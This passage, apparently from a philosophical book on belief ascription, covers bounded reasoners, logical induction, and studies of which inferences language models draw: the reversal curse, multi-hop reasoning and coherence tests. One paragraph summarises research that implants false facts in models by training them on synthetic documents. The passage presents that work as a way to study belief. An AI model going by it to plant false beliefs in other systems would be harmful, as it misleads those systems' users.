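To make such predictions, she needs to know the order in which a system draws its conclusions and what it keeps. Alechina and colleagues studied agents that reason about one another's beliefs with limited time and memory. Each agent has a store of sentences and a working memory that holds a fixed number of them. In one step, it can read a sentence into its working memory, make an inference or ask another agent for a sentence. If the memory is full, a new sentence overwrites an old one. An agent believes only what is currently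 in its working memory.

An agent can also ascribe conclusions to another agent. If it believes that the other agent has two sentences that together yield a third, and uses the relevant rule, it may conclude that the other agent will believe the third sentence at the next step. The ascription will be false if the other agent does something else at that step.

We can see how much this matters by giving the controller unlimited time and a working memory that holds three sentences. It draws a new conclusion whenever it can, and otherwise reads the next sentence it needs. In its first three steps it reads p, reads "if p then q" and infers q. The table shows what is in memory from then on, depending on which sentence the controller overwrites.

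| Step | Overwrites the oldest | Overwrites the newest |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | p; if p then q; q | p; if p then q; q |
| 4 | if p then q; q; if q then r | p; if p then q; if q then r |
| 5 | q; if q then r; r | p; if p then q; q |
| 6 | if q then r; r; if r then s | p; if p then q; if q then r |
| 7 | r; if r then s; s | p; if p then q; q |

If it overwrites the oldest sentence, it concludes at step 7 that the cellar will flood. If it overwrites the newest, it loses q, the sentence that the tank is filling, every time it reads the conditional it needs next, so it keeps deriving q again and never reaches that conclusion. An interpreter who knows only its four sentences, its rule and the size of its memory can't tell which will happen, even if she allows it more time.

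Alechina and Logan later reached a general version of this conclusion. They found that when reasoners have bounded memory and computational resources, nobody can guarantee correct ascriptions even in the limit, which means roughly however long the reasoning continues. But if an agent knows another's reasoning strategy, such as which sentences the other prefers to work on, the agent's ascriptions will be correct in the limit, though not necessarily at every moment.

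This definition of belief is stricter than we need for most purposes. At step 7, the controller has just predicted a flood and no longer has p, that the pump has stopped, in its working memory, so by this definition it no longer believes p. Since it can read p back from its store in one step, we might prefer to say that it still believes p. But this only changes whether we count what the controller can retrieve as belief. We still need to know its strategy to say whether it will ever reach r.

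Someone who has a program's code can often work out the program's strategy by reading the code. If the code is too complicated, she can copy the program in its current state, ask the copy a question, and see whether it answers in the time the original would have. This test always ends, whereas no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program would *ever* say "yes". It also passes the hard-work test, because the copy does the reasoning. She should use a fresh copy for each question, in case the program keeps its conclusions, and must not give it extra time. If she allows the controller three inferences, it will output that the cellar is going to flood, and she may wrongly ascribe this belief to the original.

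The code of a large neural network helps her less, because she can run it but can't read its strategy from the numbers. She can still run copies to test whether the network reaches a particular conclusion, but she can't safely infer from the result what it would conclude about other questions or with a different amount of time.

Without the code, she has to guess the strategy from the controller's behavior. She could ask the original controller about r, then about q, then immediately about r again. If it answered "yes" about r only the second time, she would have some evidence that it keeps its conclusions. (The original controller doesn't, so it would say both times that it doesn't know.) She could also measure how long it takes to answer. If many strategies fit the results, she can follow McCarthy again and ascribe only the consequences common to all of them.

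Kaplan and Schubert's method, in which one reasoner simulates another, assumes that both have the same belief machine. This is true of two copies of one program and roughly true of two people, but it isn't true of a person and a controller. A person who simulates a controller with her own mind sees at once that a stopped pump will lead to a flood, so she is likely to ascribe this conclusion to the controller even if it can't reach it. With a program that makes a million inferences a second, she may instead fail to ascribe consequences that she would never notice herself.

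If the cellar floods and the controller gave no warning, someone with its code can check whether it had time to infer that the flood was coming. An observer who can't see the code may be unable to tell whether the controller never reached that conclusion or reached it and still gave no warning.

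## Degrees of belief before the deduction is done

The controller in the cellar could only answer "yes" or say that it didn't know, but many programs can express degrees of belief. A chess program that has searched three moves ahead doesn't know whether White has a forced win, but it may give White a 70% chance of winning and revise this figure as it searches further. Credences like this are often the most useful beliefs to ascribe to a program that hasn't finished calculating, but they are inconsistent with probability theory, the standard theory of credences.

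### What the axioms require

Two rules of probability theory build in omniscience:

- Every logical truth has probability 1.
- If A entails B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B).

The second rule holds because, if A entails B, then B is true whenever A is, and may also be true when A is not. So Pr(B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B and not A), and the last term can't be negative.

The axioms of arithmetic entail that 113327 is prime, so anyone who is certain of the axioms must be certain that it is prime. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

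Someone testing 113327 by hand starts out much less sure. She may know that about one in 11.6 numbers of this size is prime, which gives her a credence of 0.09 that this one is. As she divides by one prime after another and gets a remainder each time, her credence should rise. The table gives the approximate share of primes among numbers of this size that pass the same tests.

| Primes she has tried | Credence that 113327 is prime |
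|---|---|
| None | 0.09 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 0.32 |
| The 8 primes up to 19 | 0.50 |
| The 25 primes up to 97 | 0.70 |
| All 67 primes up to 336 | 1 |

If she were testing 113321 instead, her credence would rise to about 0.41 after she had tried 11, then fall to 0 when she found that 13 divides it. These credences all seem sensible, but a coherent Bayesian must have credence 1 for the first number and 0 for the second from the start, and never change either.

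The table would describe ordinary Bayesian learning if the number were in a sealed envelope. Suppose a friend picks a number of about this size at random, seals it in the envelope, and tells her only which primes don't divide it. She could then coherently hold every credence in the table about "the number in the envelope is prime". But if she opens the envelope after the third division and reads 113327, coherence requires her credence to jump from 0.32 to 1 without any more arithmetic.

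Christiano's definition of epistemic dominance also requires credences that violate the axioms. His observer learned from program A's output that a number was prime. A coherent observer who had seen the number would already be certain that it was prime, and the question-answering system would have to match that observer's certainty about all of mathematics.

The usual defence of the axioms is that anyone who breaks them will accept a *Dutch book*, a set of bets certain to lose money. If the woman with credence 0.32 sells a ticket for 32 cents that pays a dollar if 113327 is prime, she is certain to lose 68 cents. But the buyer can be sure of this profit only by knowing the number is prime. Her loss shows that she knows less arithmetic than the buyer, which is no reason to call her credence irrational.

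### Good, Hacking and Garber

The statistician I. J. Good recognised this problem by 1950. He later used the term *dynamic probability* for a credence that can change through thinking alone. Chess was a natural example for him, because a player can become more or less confident of winning after ten minutes' analysis, though nothing on the board has changed. Good's term describes this change in confidence, but doesn't specify which credence the player should have at each stage.

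Ian Hacking proposed weaker axioms in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967). On his view, a logical truth must have probability 1 for a person only if she knows that it is a logical truth. His axioms permit a credence of 0.32 in 113327 being prime, but they also permit 0.0001 and 0.95. Garrabrant and colleagues object that proposals of this kind don't specify what the credence should be before someone has proved the implication.

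Daniel Garber came to the subject through a puzzle about scientific evidence. As Eells explains in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, the standard Bayesian view is that evidence E confirms a theory T, for a given person, if and only if Pr(T | E) > Pr(T). But if she already knows E, then Pr(E) = 1, and

Pr(T | E) = Pr(T and E) / Pr(E) = Pr(T).

So nothing she already knows could confirm a new theory. But astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts in a way Newton's theory couldn't explain, and physicists counted this shift as strong evidence for Einstein's general relativity.

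In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber suggested that a scientist's confidence rises in such a case because the scientist learns that the theory, T, entails the evidence, E. To allow for this, he treated "T entails E" as a simple sentence, like "it is raining", so that the axioms no longer fix its probability at 1. To give the sentence some of its normal meaning, he added a rule that anyone certain of both T and the entailment must also be certain of E.

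Let D be the sentence "T entails E". Suppose that a physicist has credence 0.2 in T, and gives D a probability of 0.8 if T is true and 0.2 if T is false. When she completes the derivation and learns D, her credence in T should become

Pr(T | D) = (0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5.

The same method works for 113327. If we treat "113327 is prime" as a simple sentence, we can use Bayes' theorem to update on the first three divisions, which raises its credence from 0.09 to 0.32.

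But Garber still required certainty about every sentence that is true merely because of how it combines simple sentences with "and", "or" and "not". These can be very hard to recognise when they contain hundreds of simple sentences, so he only reduced the problem.

### Deciding whether to calculate

The axioms also lead to bad advice. In another of Elga and Rayo's examples, Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Watson solves a difficult logic problem by noon. With seconds left, Watson can easily reach a note on which Moriarty has accidentally left the answer. Watson should obviously look at it. But the answer is a logical truth, so a coherent Watson is already certain of it. Looking at the note would take a little effort and gain him nothing, so under standard decision theory he should not look.

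If we dropped the coherence requirements altogether, Watson could have a low credence in the right answer, which would give him a reason to look. But he could also be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny, which anyone who understands "and" should see is a mistake. Elga and Rayo therefore want a decision theory that still requires some logical competence. Requiring it of a single set of credences would bring omniscience back through chains of obvious steps, so they divide credences into fragments.

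Coherence is demanding even for the few sentences someone is thinking about. Sinan Dogramaci gave an example from poker. A player about to receive a card from a full deck may assign the right probabilities to an ace (4/52), a heart (13/52) and the ace of hearts (1/52). To be coherent, she must then assign exactly 16/52 to "an ace or a heart". We wouldn't usually call her irrational if she got this sum slightly wrong in the middle of a game.

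In their theory, thinking is one of the options an agent can choose, and like any other option it has advantages and disadvantages. For example, suppose we offer a program a ticket that costs 50 cents and pays a dollar if 113327 is prime. The program has a credence of 0.32 that the number is prime, and its goal is to make money.

- Buying the ticket at once is worth 0.32 − 0.50 = −0.18 dollars on average.
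- Refusing it is worth nothing.
- Testing the number first, and buying only if it is prime, is worth 0.32 × 0.50 = 0.16 dollars, minus the cost of the test.

The program should therefore test the number if this costs less than 16 cents. If its credence were 1, it would buy the ticket immediately, and if its credence were 0, it would refuse immediately, so it wouldn't pay anything for the test in either case. An intermediate credence, unlike a coherent one, can therefore explain why a program spends time on a calculation before it acts.

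Elga and Rayo acknowledge that this could lead to a regress. Working out whether a calculation is worth doing is itself a calculation, and it also uses resources. At some point an agent has to do something without first working out whether to think about it.

### Credences as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues set a condition on how a reasoner's credences develop over an unlimited number of days, rather than on which credences it may have at one moment. They call a reasoner that meets the condition a *logical inductor*.

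The reasoner has access to a *deductive process*, which *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) compares to a theorem prover. By day n the process has produced a finite set of sentences Dₙ, and it never withdraws any of them. For example, Dₙ could contain every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. Each day the reasoner also publishes its credences. Its credence in the sentence φ on day n, written Pₙ(φ), is the price at which anyone can buy or sell a share worth a dollar if φ is true and nothing if φ is false.

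A *trader* is a rule for placing orders. On day n its order has the form

Tₙ = ξ₁(φ₁ − Pₙ(φ₁)) + … + ξₖ(φₖ − Pₙ(φₖ)).

Here ξ₁ is the number of shares of φ₁ that the trader buys, or sells if ξ₁ is negative. The bracket is the profit on each share, with φ₁ counting as 1 if true and 0 if false. The number of shares may depend on past and present prices, but only continuously, so a tiny change in price can't make a trader switch suddenly from buying to selling. A trader is *efficient* if the time it needs to work out its order for day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n.

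A trader may hold shares in sentences that nobody has yet proved or refuted. To value these shares on day n, we consider every way of labelling sentences true or false that respects "and", "or" and "not" and makes every sentence in Dₙ true. Each labelling gives the trader's holdings a possible value. The trader *exploits* the reasoner if these values, across all days, never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no efficient trader exploits.

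Suppose a reasoner keeps its credence that 113327 is prime at 0.32 forever, and the deductive process proves on day 100 that the number is prime. A trader that buys one share every day risks $31.68 over the first 99 days. From day 100, each share it has bought is certain to be worth a dollar, 68 cents more than it paid, so its profit grows without limit as it keeps buying. The reasoner is therefore not a logical inductor. To be one, it must eventually raise its credence towards 1.

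A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever settle. Suppose the process can prove "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ alone. If a share of φ costs 20 cents and a share of ψ costs 30, a trader can buy ten of each for $5. Once the process proves "φ or ψ", these shares are together worth at least $10 under every remaining labelling. A trader that could keep doing this would exploit the reasoner.

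This condition weakens the rule against Dutch books. Anyone who knows one more theorem than the reasoner can make a Dutch book against it, but to exploit the reasoner under this condition, a trader has to make unlimited profits from a limited risk, using an efficient method. Garrabrant and colleagues say that Aaronson's work on computational complexity was one of their inspirations. They limit the methods available to someone betting against a reasoner, much as Aaronson limited those available to someone interpreting a waterfall as playing chess.

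### What logical inductors learn

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's credence in each sentence converges. If a price kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could make at least 20 cents each time by buying low and selling high. They also prove that the limiting credences obey the axioms of probability, so a logical inductor becomes omniscient about theorems only after infinitely many days.

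A simpler program could achieve this for theorems by giving every sentence a credence of 0 until someone proved it. A logical inductor also learns patterns in theorems before the proofs arrive. Suppose that φ₁, φ₂, φ₃ and so on are all theorems, and that we can write each one down efficiently, however long its proof may be. Then

Pₙ(φₙ) → 1 as n grows.

For example, a slow program might always output 0, 1 or 2, though nobody can prove this for all inputs at once. Writing "the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n" takes a moment, but checking it may take centuries. The theorem guarantees that by day n, for large enough n, the reasoner is almost certain of the nth statement. If the reasoner's credence kept falling below 0.9, a trader could buy a share in the statement for less than 90 cents, wait for the proof, collect a dollar and start again. The trader would never have more than a dollar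 at risk, and its profits would grow without limit. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the reasoner to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

Another theorem covers sequences of true and false statements with no pattern that an efficient trader can find. If a fraction p of the statements are true, and no efficient method (even one that uses the prices) can pick out a group with a different fraction, then the reasoner's credence in the nth statement on day n approaches p. So if certain very distant digits of π are hard to predict, its credence that any given one of them is a 7 will approach 0.1. If it stayed at 0.2, a trader could sell a share in each such claim and gain about 10 cents per share on average.

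This theorem doesn't give the figure of 0.32 for 113327. By day n, an efficient trader has time to test the number n by division, so for large n the reasoner must already be almost certain whether n is prime. On earlier days, its credence should plausibly depend on which tests traders have had time to do, but that doesn't determine a credence for any particular number.

Logical inductors also come to trust their own future credences. If f(n) is a day later than n, then

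Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ Eₙ[P_f(n)(φₙ)],

where Eₙ is the reasoner's expectation on day n and the two sides get closer as n grows. The woman testing 113327 has credences that fit this rule. After trying 2, 3 and 5, she has a 1 in 7 chance of finding that 7 is a factor, which would lower her credence to 0. Otherwise it will rise to about 0.376. The average is 6/7 × 0.376, or 0.32, which is her present credence.

A stronger theorem states, roughly, that if the reasoner learns its later credence in φ will be above p, its present credence given this information is at least p. The reasoner defers to itself with more time to think, much as Christiano's observer defers to a better-informed system. But it shouldn't always defer. Let φ be the sentence "my later credence in this sentence will be below 0.5". If the reasoner learns that its later credence will be exactly 0.5, it should conclude that φ is false. The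 theorem avoids this by letting the reasoner learn its later credences only approximately. Christiano likewise lets his observer learn only facts that it could confirm by reading the two sets of beliefs to limited precision.

### Finding prices that no trader can beat

It may seem impossible to satisfy every efficient trader at once, since the traders respond to the prices. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that there is a computable way to do it, whatever the deductive process. Suppose a trader buys 10 × (0.3 − x) shares of some sentence when the price is x, where a negative number means selling. At a price of 30 cents it does nothing, so it can't make a profit. If a second trader buys 5 × (0.6 − x) shares, we add the two orders together:

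10 × (0.3 − x) + 5 × (0.6 − x) = 6 − 15x.

This is zero at a price of 40 cents, which is between the two traders' opinions and closer to the opinion of the one that trades more heavily.

This works because a trader's orders must change continuously with prices. Let χ be a sentence that is true if and only if its price today is below 50 cents. A trader that could buy χ below 50 cents and sell it at 50 or above would profit at any price. A continuous trader that buys at low prices and sells at high ones must do neither at some price in between. For many sentences at once, Brouwer's fixed point theorem guarantees prices at which the combined order can't make money. The algorithm uses prices close enough to these that any total profit remains limited.

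The rest of the algorithm combines infinitely many traders into one. It lists the efficient traders, gives each a budget so that none can lose more than a fixed amount, and includes more of them every day. It combines them so that if any efficient trader could exploit the prices, the combined trader could too. Since the algorithm chooses prices that the combined trader can't exploit, no efficient trader can exploit them either.

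### Which credences does a program have?

Logical induction rules out very little when we use it to judge the credences we ascribe to a real program. If we replaced a logical inductor's credences for the first million days, or any other finite number, with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor, because a trader could win only a limited amount from them. We only ever observe a program for a finite time, so no record of its credences could show that it isn't a logical inductor. The theorems about learning patterns also set no limit on how long the learning takes.

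The algorithm is also far from practical, as Garrabrant and colleagues admit. It has to find prices that are safe against a growing collection of traders, and it has no way to select the questions worth working on, so it couldn't determine whether testing 113327 is worth 16 cents. They note that a stricter definition of "efficient" would produce a faster but less intelligent reasoner. This might bring the standard closer to what a given program can do, but the guarantees would still apply only in the long run.

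An interpreter can still use the idea of a trader informally. Suppose a program has checked only that 2, 3 and 5 don't divide any of 1,000 numbers, and it gives an average credence of 0.6 to the claims that they are prime. If 320 of the numbers are prime, someone who sold one share in each claim at the program's prices would make $280. The program's credences are therefore worse than those of someone who knows only how common primes are. But this doesn't show that the program lacks these credences, since people have bad credences too.

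Garrabrant and colleagues' reasoner writes its credences in a table every day, so they don't have to work out which credences it has. They require the table to separate what the reasoner already believes from what it could work out with more time. Program A, which tests 113327 by dividing, keeps no such table. After it has tried 2, 3 and 5, an interpreter who knows how common primes are might ascribe to it a credence of 0.32 that the number is prime. But nothing in the program represents how common primes are, and it would carry on dividing whatever the figure was. The interpreter would be supplying the credence herself, as she did when she turned the burglar alarm's signal into a probability using what she knew about the house.

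We would have better grounds for ascribing a credence to the program that we offered a 50-cent ticket if we also let it pay to test 113327 before deciding whether to buy. Suppose it pays for the test when the test costs 10 cents, but refuses both the test and the ticket when the test costs 20 cents. If it is trying to make money and values money linearly, its credence that the number is prime must be between 0.2 and 0.4.

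## Which consequences language models draw

We can read the code of the controller in the cellar to work out which inferences it will make. Nobody can do this with the weights of a large language model, but researchers can test its inferences by asking it questions. They check that the model answers two questions correctly, then ask a third whose answer follows from the first two answers. If the model's beliefs were closed under logical consequence and it reported them, it would always answer the third question correctly.

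A wrong answer has several possible explanations. The model may not have the belief. It may have an internal state that represents the answer, or part of it, but be unable to use that state for this question. Or it may have the belief but be marked wrong anyway, perhaps because it has learned to avoid the subject or because the scoring program rejects its wording.

### The reversal curse

The shortest of these inferences goes from "A is B" to "B is A". Berglund, Tong and colleagues tested it in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) by training GPT-3 further on invented facts, such as that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings, with the name always first for some facts and the description always first for others.

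When given a description and asked for the name, the model was right 96.7% of the time if it had learned the description first, and never if it had learned the name first. When given a name and asked for the description, it was right 50.0% of the time if it had learned the name first, and 0.1% if it had learned the description first.

The model seems to lack the belief rather than fail to report it. If it knew who directed the film but failed to say so, we would expect it to give her name a somewhat higher probability than other names. Berglund and colleagues found no detectable difference in probability between the correct name and a random one.

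"Daphne Barrington is the director of the film" and "the director of the film is Daphne Barrington" are true in the same situations, so on the classical picture of belief, anyone who believes one believes the other. But the model has this information only for questions that mention Barrington, not for those that mention the film, so even this small part of logical omniscience fails. Similarly, the crossword solver could spell "dreamt" but couldn't find a word ending in MT. Models easily reverse such a sentence when it is in the prompt, so they can make the inference itself.

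The evidence from real facts is less clear. GPT-4 could name 79% of the parents of 1,000 celebrities, including Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Berglund and colleagues then gave it the parent from each of the resulting 1,573 pairs and asked for the child. It succeeded only 33% of the time, even though they counted one correct answer in ten attempts as a success. GPT-4 might have learned to withhold information about private individuals, in which case some of these failures were refusals to answer. But Llama-1 models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

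Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to Zipf's law, the tendency for a few items to be very common in text and most to be rare. The training method matters more than the amount of data. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, which has a different training objective, and found that GLM scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. Golovneva and colleagues got much better results by also training models on text with the word order reversed but names kept intact.

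A model that answers in both directions may not have inferred one from the other. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports little evidence that models trained to overcome the reversal curse use a single representation for both directions. The models seemed to store each fact twice. We can ascribe both beliefs to such a model, but its success gives us no reason to expect it to reverse a fact it has learned in only one direction.

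### Two facts learned separately

Many consequences depend on combining facts. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, invented 693 married couples and a birthplace for one member of each. For example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. They trained four models, including GPT-4o, on these facts in separate documents. For 450 of the couples, they also trained the models on the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", so that the models could learn how to answer such questions. They then asked the same kind of question about the other 243 couples.

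The models recalled the separate facts perfectly, but did no better than chance when they had to answer the combined question immediately. The two models whose probabilities Balesni and colleagues could examine gave the right city about as low a probability as a city taken from the answer to another question. As with the reversed names, nothing suggests that the models had reached the conclusion without stating it.

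The models did better under other conditions. They correctly answered some questions that required combining two facts when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt. They also had some success when only one of the facts was invented. For example, after learning that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala, a model could sometimes say who created her favourite language. Accuracy averaged about 20% across 17 sets of such facts. The model knew only about 65% of the real facts, so it combined the two facts in roughly three in ten of the cases where it could have.

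In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some of these people, the training text also included combined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The best mixture of texts raised accuracy on new questions that combined facts about these people to 76%. For people who appeared only in separate biographies, accuracy stayed at 1 or 2% with every mixture, although the models got up to 97% of single facts right.

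Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people rather than a general method of combining facts. Their largest model had 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), so this conclusion may not hold for the largest current models. Still, the result is a reason not to ascribe all consequences of the same form after testing only a few. An interpreter who tested only the first group of people would greatly overestimate what the model could infer about the second.

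### Accuracy by number of hops

Each fact that a question requires is called a *hop*. "In what year was the director of *Jaws* born?" has two hops, and each further relation adds another. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested how accuracy changes as hops are added, using chains of up to six real facts from Wikidata, a public database. The models answered without written reasoning, and each was tested only on chains whose separate facts it had answered correctly. Another test put similar facts in the prompt under invented names, mixed with facts from 16 other chains, so that the model couldn't use its memory.

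Three large models, from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families, combined two facts from memory 37 to 64% of the time, but none combined four or more facts more than 12% of the time. When the prompt contained the facts, all three models combined two facts every time and three facts at least 94% of the time. Accuracy then fell quickly. Kimi scored 81% with four facts, 58% with five and 29% with six, while the other two did no better than chance with six.

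The models did much better when they had the facts both in memory and in the prompt. When the prompt contained the facts under their real names, they answered 36 to 71% of six-hop questions, compared with 2 to 6% from memory alone and 4 to 29% from the prompt alone.

| Facts to combine | Separate facts | Immediate answer to the two-hop question |
|---|---|---|
| Two invented facts from separate documents (Balesni and colleagues) | Perfect recall | Chance |
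| One invented and one real fact (Balesni and colleagues) | Over 99% and about 65% | About 20% |
| Two real facts from memory (Detkov and colleagues) | All known | 37–64% |
| Two facts in the prompt (Detkov and colleagues) | All given | 100% |

Some of the successes with real facts may not involve inference. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested three models with between one and two billion parameters on 20 real two-hop chains. The models could state nearly every separate fact and answered 11 or 12 of the combined questions in their first wording. But one chain went from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris, which a model could get right just by associating the tower with its city. Tests with invented facts rule out such shortcuts, though they may underestimate what models can do, since people rarely teach a model two isolated facts in this way.

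Putting facts in the prompt doesn't guarantee success either. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) gave models the birth years of three people, stated which of them each of three other people shared a birth year with, and asked when one of the other three was born. Even models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, didn't reliably beat the 33.3% accuracy of guessing. These models had far less training than the largest commercial ones, which probably explains much of the difference from Detkov and colleagues' results.

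Whether a model draws a consequence also depends on the form of the question. Detkov and colleagues listed the links in a random network of 50 to 60 points and asked models to name a point exactly two links from a given one. The three large models named a direct neighbour correctly at least 99% of the time, but a point two links away only 9 to 40% of the time. Each point had about three links, so roughly one point in seven was at the right distance, and the worst of these scores is no better than guessing. The same models easily followed two hops along a chain of named relations. An interpreter therefore can't ascribe to a model every consequence within two hops, even when the prompt contains all the facts.

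### Where the inference stops

The models' mistakes help show which steps of an inference they completed. When the models in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* were wrong, they typically answered with the linking fact. For example, a model asked for the capital of Hamlet's country might answer "Denmark". It seems to have identified the country but not gone on to find its capital. We can ascribe to it the belief that Hamlet's country is Denmark, and the separate belief that Denmark's capital is Copenhagen, without ascribing the belief that the capital of Hamlet's country is Copenhagen.

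Models may fail to combine two facts because of the order in which they look them up. Information passes through a network's layers in one direction, so a model that finds the linking person in layer 20 can't then look up that person's birthplace if it is stored in layer 10. Balesni and colleagues tested this explanation by storing the first facts in earlier layers of Llama 3 and the second facts in later ones. The model still couldn't combine them, so the order can't be the only obstacle.

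Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found another obstacle in a small eight-layer network. They trained it on invented facts, some of which also appeared in two-hop questions. The network learned to answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had appeared in such questions during training, even when the first had not. If the second fact had appeared only on its own, accuracy stayed near chance.

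By the fifth layer, the network had usually identified the linking entity. For questions it could answer, Zhang and colleagues replaced this part of its internal state with the state for the same entity taken from a different fact. Late in training, the network usually still gave the right answer, so the state seems to represent the entity itself and not just one way of asking about it. The problem was in the later layers, which hadn't learned to look up a further fact. When the network learned single facts, its earlier layers had already found the answer, and its later layers only had to turn that answer into a word.

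Zhang and colleagues then trained only the later layers on the single facts, presented as internal states instead of words. This substantially improved the answers to two-hop questions, although the extra training contained none. They got consistently good results by passing the network's internal states through the same layers twice.

This is a clear case of a belief that one part of a system can use and another can't. The network had the second fact and answered direct questions about it, but couldn't reach it from the linking entity. The conclusion itself was still missing. If we ascribed it to the network because both premises were somewhere inside, we would wrongly predict its answer. (In the Dallas circuit, by contrast, the features for Texas did lead to the right capital.)

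### A conclusion reached a few sentences later

Most of these models do much better if they can write down their reasoning. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, models that could only guess where Russ's spouse was born usually answered correctly after writing that Russ is married to Hay. Hay's name is then in the text the model reads, so the remaining question, where Hay was born, takes only one hop.

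Before the model writes this sentence, we have no evidence that it believes Russ's spouse was born in Showing. A few words later it does believe this, though nobody has told it anything new, just as nobody gave new information to the student who factored 8633 with a pencil. So when we ascribe a belief to a model, we have to say when it has the belief and how much it has been allowed to write. If the model has to answer immediately and names the wrong city, it would be unfair to call this a lie just because it could have found the right one in two sentences.

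In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) measured how many failures disappear with more reasoning. They asked models questions about historical dates, such as which of four events happened after the signing of Magna Carta. They checked that a model gave each date consistently across several wordings of the question, then looked at the questions it still got wrong. At first, Qwen3-8B could write up to four sentences before answering. When they let it reason for much longer, it corrected 23 of 32 failures on questions that needed four or more facts. But its answers about single dates became slightly less consistent, so longer reasoning can also disturb beliefs that a model already has.

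Yu and colleagues reviewed 251 answers from several models that had been marked wrong, and judged that 70 of them contained substantially correct reasoning and were marked wrong because of the scoring or the format. In the other 181, the models had made real mistakes, such as losing track of a date or confusing the boundaries of a period.

They also found that models that recall facts equally reliably can differ greatly in what they infer from them. Qwen3-8B and DeepHermes-3 both gave about 88% consistent answers about single dates. When comparing two dates they knew, Qwen3-8B made no mistakes in 17 cases, while DeepHermes-3 failed in 9 of 19. These samples are small, but training also improved another model's inferences, though its knowledge of single dates hardly changed. After Yu and colleagues trained it on questions with two and four facts, its failure rate fell from 69.8% to 24.5% on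 four-fact questions, but only from 81.1% to 74.2% on eight-fact questions. A list of what a model knows is therefore a poor guide to what it can work out, even if we also know how much time it has.

### Changing one belief

If a model's beliefs were closed under consequence, changing one would change every belief that depended on it. This often doesn't happen in real models. Detkov and colleagues describe models that learn who has been elected president and can name that person's spouse, but can't answer when asked who the president's spouse is. This is another two-hop question, which combines a new fact with an old one.

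Old conclusions can also survive an edit because the model stored them separately. Suppose developers edit a model so that it answers "Sydney" when asked for Australia's capital. If the model had also memorised that Australia's prime minister works in Canberra, the edit may leave that answer unchanged. The two answers are then hard to reconcile, and we may hesitate to say the model believes Sydney is the capital, since it may only have learned a new reply to one question.

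In *Believe It or Not*, Stewart Slocum and colleagues (2025) proposed tests of whether a model believes a fact implanted in it. They checked whether the fact affects the model's answers to related questions, including estimates several steps removed, and whether the model keeps to the fact when someone challenges the model or asks it to examine its own beliefs. They also used probes to see whether the model represents the fact internally as it represents things it learned in the ordinary way.

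Simple prompts did poorly on these tests, and so did techniques that directly edit a small part of the network. Training a model on many artificial documents that treated the fact as true often worked much better. This method still had trouble with facts that contradict basic knowledge about the world, which models often gave up under pressure and represented differently from genuine beliefs.

These tests give better grounds for ascribing a belief than a single correct answer does. But the trained model could still answer questions related to a fact without inferring anything. Another language model writes the artificial documents and may mention many of the fact's consequences in them, which the trained model could then repeat. To test the trained model's own inferences, researchers have to ask about consequences that none of the documents contain.

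### Coherent answers without inference

The same difficulty affects tests of logical coherence. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked models about sets of three statements from the Leap-of-Thought dataset, such as "a bird has a wing", "a blackbird is a bird" and "a blackbird has a wing". They counted a model that accepted the first two statements as coherent if it also accepted the third. They discarded 593 of the 1,289 sets because of flaws such as wrong labels.

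By this measure, Claude 2.0 scored 72.6%, GPT-4 84.7%, and Claude Instant 1.2 88.6%. Ward and colleagues take such results as evidence that models can exhibit consistent beliefs, but they acknowledge that simple questions and answers give only a narrow view of belief.

But a model could score this well without making any inferences. GPT-4 answered about 90% of all the separate questions correctly. Imagine a program that looks up each answer on its own and makes random mistakes 10% of the time. If every statement about a property is true, then whenever the program accepts the first two statements, it has a 90% chance of accepting the third. If only half of the sets concern true properties, its coherence is

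0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

GPT-4's 84.7% is between these figures. The models may well have inferred some answers, but the score alone doesn't show that they did, because most models can recall that blackbirds have wings without inferring it. Statements about an invented species would be a better test.

Coherence also applies to degrees of belief, but there it requires less than full closure. Someone can be fairly sure of each of several facts and less sure that they are all true. If their credence in each of four facts is 0.95, coherence requires a credence of at least 1 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.8 that all four are true. Modest doubts about each fact therefore can't explain why Detkov and colleagues' models got at most 12% of four-hop questions right from memory.

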